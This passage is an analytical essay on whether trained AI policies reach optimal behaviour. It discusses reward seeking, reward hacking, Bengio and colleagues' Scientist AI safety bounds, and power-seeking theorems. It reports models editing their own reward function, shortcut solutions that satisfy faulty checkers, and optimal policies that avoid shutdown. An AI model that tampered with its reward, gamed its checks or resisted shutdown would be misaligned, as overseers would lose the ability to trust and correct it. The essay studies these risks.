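Comparing two models gives a minimum for the gap of the worse one. No model's expected loss can be below the entropy of the text distribution, so if one model has a loss of 2.4 and another has 2.1 on the same distribution, the first has a gap of at least 0.3. The comparison puts no upper limit on either gap.

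Researchers estimate the entropy by training models of increasing size on increasing amounts of data and fitting a curve to their losses. The curve is usually a constant plus terms that shrink as a power of model size, data or computation. The constant is the loss the curve predicts for unlimited resources, so it is an estimate of the entropy. The rest of a model's loss is its estimated gap.

The estimate of the constant is sensitive to small errors because the constant lies outside the range of the data. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. The second improvement is 60 per cent of the first. If every later improvement is also 60 per cent of the one before, the loss approaches a constant of 2.00, and the third model has a gap of 0.36. If the third loss were 2.38, the constant would be 2.11 and the gap 0.27,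 so a change of less than 1 per cent in one measurement would reduce the estimated gap by a quarter.

The constant, like the ceiling in reinforcement learning, also depends on the training recipe. If every model in the series shares a weakness that more computation does not remove, the fitted constant includes the resulting loss as well as the entropy, so the estimated gap is too small.

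## Arguments that assume training reaches the optimum

Trained policies usually fall short of the optimum, in both games and language models, but several well-known arguments about AI describe a trained system by describing the best possible policy. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) states that a system's optimal strategy for maximising reward, if feasible, is to take control of the reward mechanism and then protect itself. This is plausible as a claim about the optimal policy, because a policy that can set its own reward to the maximum indefinitely cannot get more by earning it. It does not establish whether gradient descent would produce such a policy.

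### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Three different claims about the robot are easy to confuse:

- It scores high, meaning that it collects a lot of reward.
- It represents reward, meaning that its network contains information that predicts when the trainer will press the button.
- It values reward, meaning that it would press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor.

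The objective J measures only the score. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a high score gives little reason to expect a system to value reward. Turner's test is whether the system reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. A system could pass this test without representing reward anywhere in its network, because the test concerns only its choices.

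The essay is about policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, where reward determines how the program changes the weights. Nothing requires the policy to treat reward as a goal. While the robot earns reward, its network is processing images of rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen rubbish-collecting behaviour in similar situations. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but no earlier update has reinforced pressing it.

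Turner first put this more strongly, saying that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but withdrew that wording in November 2022 because it is not true in general. In the three-answer example, for instance, the base model draws C only 1 per cent of the time. When it does, a step of size 1 raises C's logit by 0.99, so an update can create a tendency that was almost absent before.

Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the optimum don't settle whether real training reaches it, because they assume more exploration than any real system attempts. Turner adds that the same theorems would imply that a learner must travel across the world for an extremely rewarding drug. The convergence theorem for softmax gradient ascent similarly requires that training sometimes start from every state.

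Another common argument is that training selects for reward and so must produce systems that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal.

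Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied in the comments on the essay. He agreed that gradient descent will not find optimal policies, but did not see why this should change the conclusion. Anyone arguing from suboptimality has to identify how training falls short, and he found no specific training failure described in the essay that would rule out reward-seeking.

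Christiano argued that because real reward signals are imperfect, a system that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He saw this as a strong reason to expect gradient descent to favour reward-seeking. He also doubted that training can only strengthen reasoning that is already present, since language models start without any grasp of what words mean and acquire it through gradient descent.

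Turner responded that supervised learning supplies a gradient towards the correct output, whereas a reinforcement learner gets feedback only on what it does. For example, a system that has learned to collect raspberries, for a reward of 1 each, might have the option of entering a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If it foresees that getting the blueberry would change what it pursues, it may stay out of the maze, and the reward of 100 then never contributes to an update. Another commenter objected that a system able to predict its own updates could also predict the larger reward and would seek it.

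Turner's response is strongest for rewards that a policy almost never samples. If a policy tampers with its reward once in a billion episodes, a run of a million episodes has about a one in a thousand chance of including any tampering. Ordinary grading errors are far more common. Suppose that in 10 per cent of tasks a faulty checker rejects the honest solution and accepts a shortcut. A policy that solves every task honestly has J = 0.9, and one that always satisfies the checker has J = 1. The gradient will favour the shortcut in those tasks as soon as the policy samples it.

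Many trained language models fall short by more than 0.1, so the honest policy could persist through a finite training run, but we can't count on that. Even if the policy learns the shortcut, it need not value reward, because it may only have learned a rule for that kind of task. Christiano's argument therefore gives good reason to expect high scores, some reason to expect a representation of what the checker accepts, and weaker reason to expect a system that values reward.

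Another response to Turner is that researchers also select for reward, because they compare training methods and keep those that reach higher scores. This can bring later systems closer to the optimum than any single run would. The recipes that raised the fitted ceiling on mathematics problems are an example. But researchers also select for low cost and for methods that work on many tasks, and they are still comparing scores.

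### Is reward hacking evidence?

Language models now often cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test results into the code. Many people call this reward hacking and ask whether it refutes Turner's essay. In a later post, Turner argues that the term covers two behaviours. One is raising the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. The other is specification gaming, which includes faking test results. Turner made no prediction about specification gaming in the essay.

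An experiment by Anthropic bears more directly on the dispute. Researchers trained versions of its model Claude on tasks that allowed increasingly blatant specification gaming, beginning with flattery, and then tested whether they would edit their own reward function. They did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts the low rate as support for his view, while Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that AI systems have begun to attempt such tampering.

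The rate alone is not enough to choose between them, because it does not show why the model edited the function. Turner adds that even written reasoning that mentions reward is ambiguous. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

Since 2022, Turner has come to consider systems that value reward more likely. In the essay, Turner reasoned mainly about systems that learn about reward late in training. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so updates can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner still predicts that standard training alone will not produce a system that reliably prefers reward to the finished task.

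### A predictor that is safe at the optimum

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues regard reward maximisation as dangerous and propose a different objective whose optimum would be safe. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One network would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions with conditional probabilities.

The correct probability of a theory h given the data is proportional to w(h), its prior probability times the probability of the data if the theory is true. This target has the same form as the tilted distribution, with the prior in place of the base model and the probability of the data in place of exp(r/β). A suitable loss is the average over theories of

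( log q(h) + log Z − log w(h) )²

where q(h) is the network's probability for the theory and Z is a number that the program learns alongside it. The loss is zero for every theory only if q equals the correct distribution. GFlowNets, which are among the methods the proposal suggests, use losses of this kind.

The safety argument depends on this optimum being fixed and unique. The data and the prior fix the target, so more computation should bring the network closer to correct probabilities. In reinforcement learning, more computation might instead help a system discover how to tamper with its reward. If several answers had zero loss, a hidden process in the network could choose among them in order to influence events. Several answers can have zero loss when a question assumes something impossible, because the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero and any answer fits. The proposal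 therefore excludes such questions.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained with finite computation will make errors, and that it may miss good theories altogether. Suppose three theories have w = 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04, so their correct probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A network could assign probability 2/3 to the first theory and 1/3 to the second, and never propose the third. With Z = 0.06, its loss would be zero on every theory it samples.

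One proposed remedy is to supply existing scientific theories as candidates. Another is to estimate how uncertain the network's answers are, so that safety checks can use cautious thresholds. These measures should reduce errors, but they do not guarantee that the network has found every good theory.

A small average loss can also hide a serious error. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns an action that is harmful with probability 0.99, and the network outputs 0.01. If all its other outputs are exact, its average KL divergence from the correct probabilities is only 0.00045. A safety check that relied on this network would approve the harmful action.

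### A bound for every training step

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to address the period before training reaches the optimum. They add a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by at least a threshold amount. The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it could release harmful answers if the predictor underestimates harm. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering.

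The proof has four steps:

1. Sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
3. Assume that training never multiplies the share within a band by more than a factor C.
4. At every training step, the share in each band is then at most C × R, and so is the average over all bands.

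The probability that a run has produced a dangerous predictor by any given training step is therefore at most C × R. The third step of the argument is an added assumption, and the rest is algebra. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues support this assumption by requiring that no training signal depend on what happens after deployment. Without such a signal, nothing directly pushes training towards dangerous predictors. Training could still concentrate on them by accident if they share some feature that it favours, and the theorem does not determine how large C is.

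If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a thousand. If C is a million, the bound is 1 and gives no assurance. The predictor might still be safe, but the only remaining argument for its safety would be the one about the optimum, which training has not yet reached.

The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each error occurred in 1 per cent of predictors, independently of the others, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this as a rough illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

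In a network with shared weights, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A single flaw, such as underrating one kind of psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one in a million predictors within some band had that flaw, R would be at least one in a million.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. A search can refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none does not prove it. The bands that matter most are also hard to sample, because a network with random weights almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

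The exact optimum is not automatically safe either. The paper's argument requires a separate condition that a perfect predictor behind the guardrail stays within the limit over the whole deployment, because small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000.

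### Theorems about power-seeking

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for optimal policies. They define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

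Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s) is the highest discounted reward obtainable from s onwards. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the system can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the system can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

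The main theorems use a counting argument, which a simplified version of Pac-Man illustrates. Suppose the player can die at once, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, so the optimal policy survives in the other four. With 1,000 outcomes that require survival, death would be best in one assignment in 1,001.

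Shutdown often resembles death in that it is a single final state, while staying in operation leads to many. The theorems imply that avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal in such environments for policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. The results cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

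The count also ignores how much better the optimal choice is than the alternatives. If the values are 10 for the apple, 9.99 for death and 0 for the cherry, a policy that chooses death is suboptimal by only 0.01. Noisy training may not detect a difference that small. The theorems also give equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose.

Turner and Tadepalli (*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, 2022) dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure whose choice depends on adjustable settings, such as a reward function. Suppose each setting that leads to death has n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two death settings share any of these rearrangements. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A rule that always chooses death does not meet this condition,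 but a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 meets it with n = 5, although it optimises nothing.

Whether a training algorithm meets the condition depends on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli consider Montezuma's Revenge with rewards for the items the player holds at the end. DQN never learns to leave the first room, whichever items are rewarded, so swapping the rewards has no effect on whether it leaves. An algorithm that explores better might stay in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two values would then make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms generally respond more to such swaps.

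The 2022 theorem therefore assumes that changing the reward redirects the trained policy, instead of assuming that training reaches the optimum. Training can satisfy either assumption without the other. In the three-answer example with a KL penalty at β = 1, A keeps a probability of at least 77 per cent at the optimum, however the rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 are assigned. A run that reached this optimum exactly would still favour A under every assignment. At β = 0.1, the answer with the highest reward becomes the most likely in all six cases. A strong penalty thus preserves the base model's tendencies, whether safe or harmful.

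David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that such results support the conclusions people draw from them. He argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he adds that the argument for existential risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. The theorems do leave a large gap. They are about how many settings lead a policy to keep its options open, but the case for catastrophe also requires that training on the rewards people actually choose produces systems that take power from humans.

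Turner has since criticised the paper on optimal policies as well, for making the mistake that *Reward is not the optimization target* attacks.

### Behaviour outside training

Even a proof that a policy is optimal on the training distribution would not show how it behaves elsewhere. In one documented case, an agent ignored the coin after researchers moved it from its position in training.

During training, a policy that goes to the coin, one that goes to the coin's usual location, and one that values reward itself all take the same actions and earn the same reward. If they play perfectly, all three have a gap of zero, and further training on the same levels would not distinguish them by their scores. Which one a run produces depends on other things, such as the initial weights and the features the network learns most easily.

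The predictor proposed by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty because its target defines a correct probability for every valid question, including those that never appear in training. They describe this as turning a problem of generalisation into one of optimisation. An error on an unfamiliar question then counts as a shortfall from the optimum, but a finite training run still checks only some of the questions.

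More varied training levels would also help in the coin game, as long as the remaining gap is small enough. Suppose the coin is away from its usual place in 1 per cent of levels, collecting it earns 1, and the agent collects it in all the other levels. If the agent always misses the moved coin, its gap is 0.01, which is smaller than many of the gaps researchers have measured. To guarantee that the agent collects the moved coin at least 90 per cent of the time, the gap would have to be no more than 0.001.
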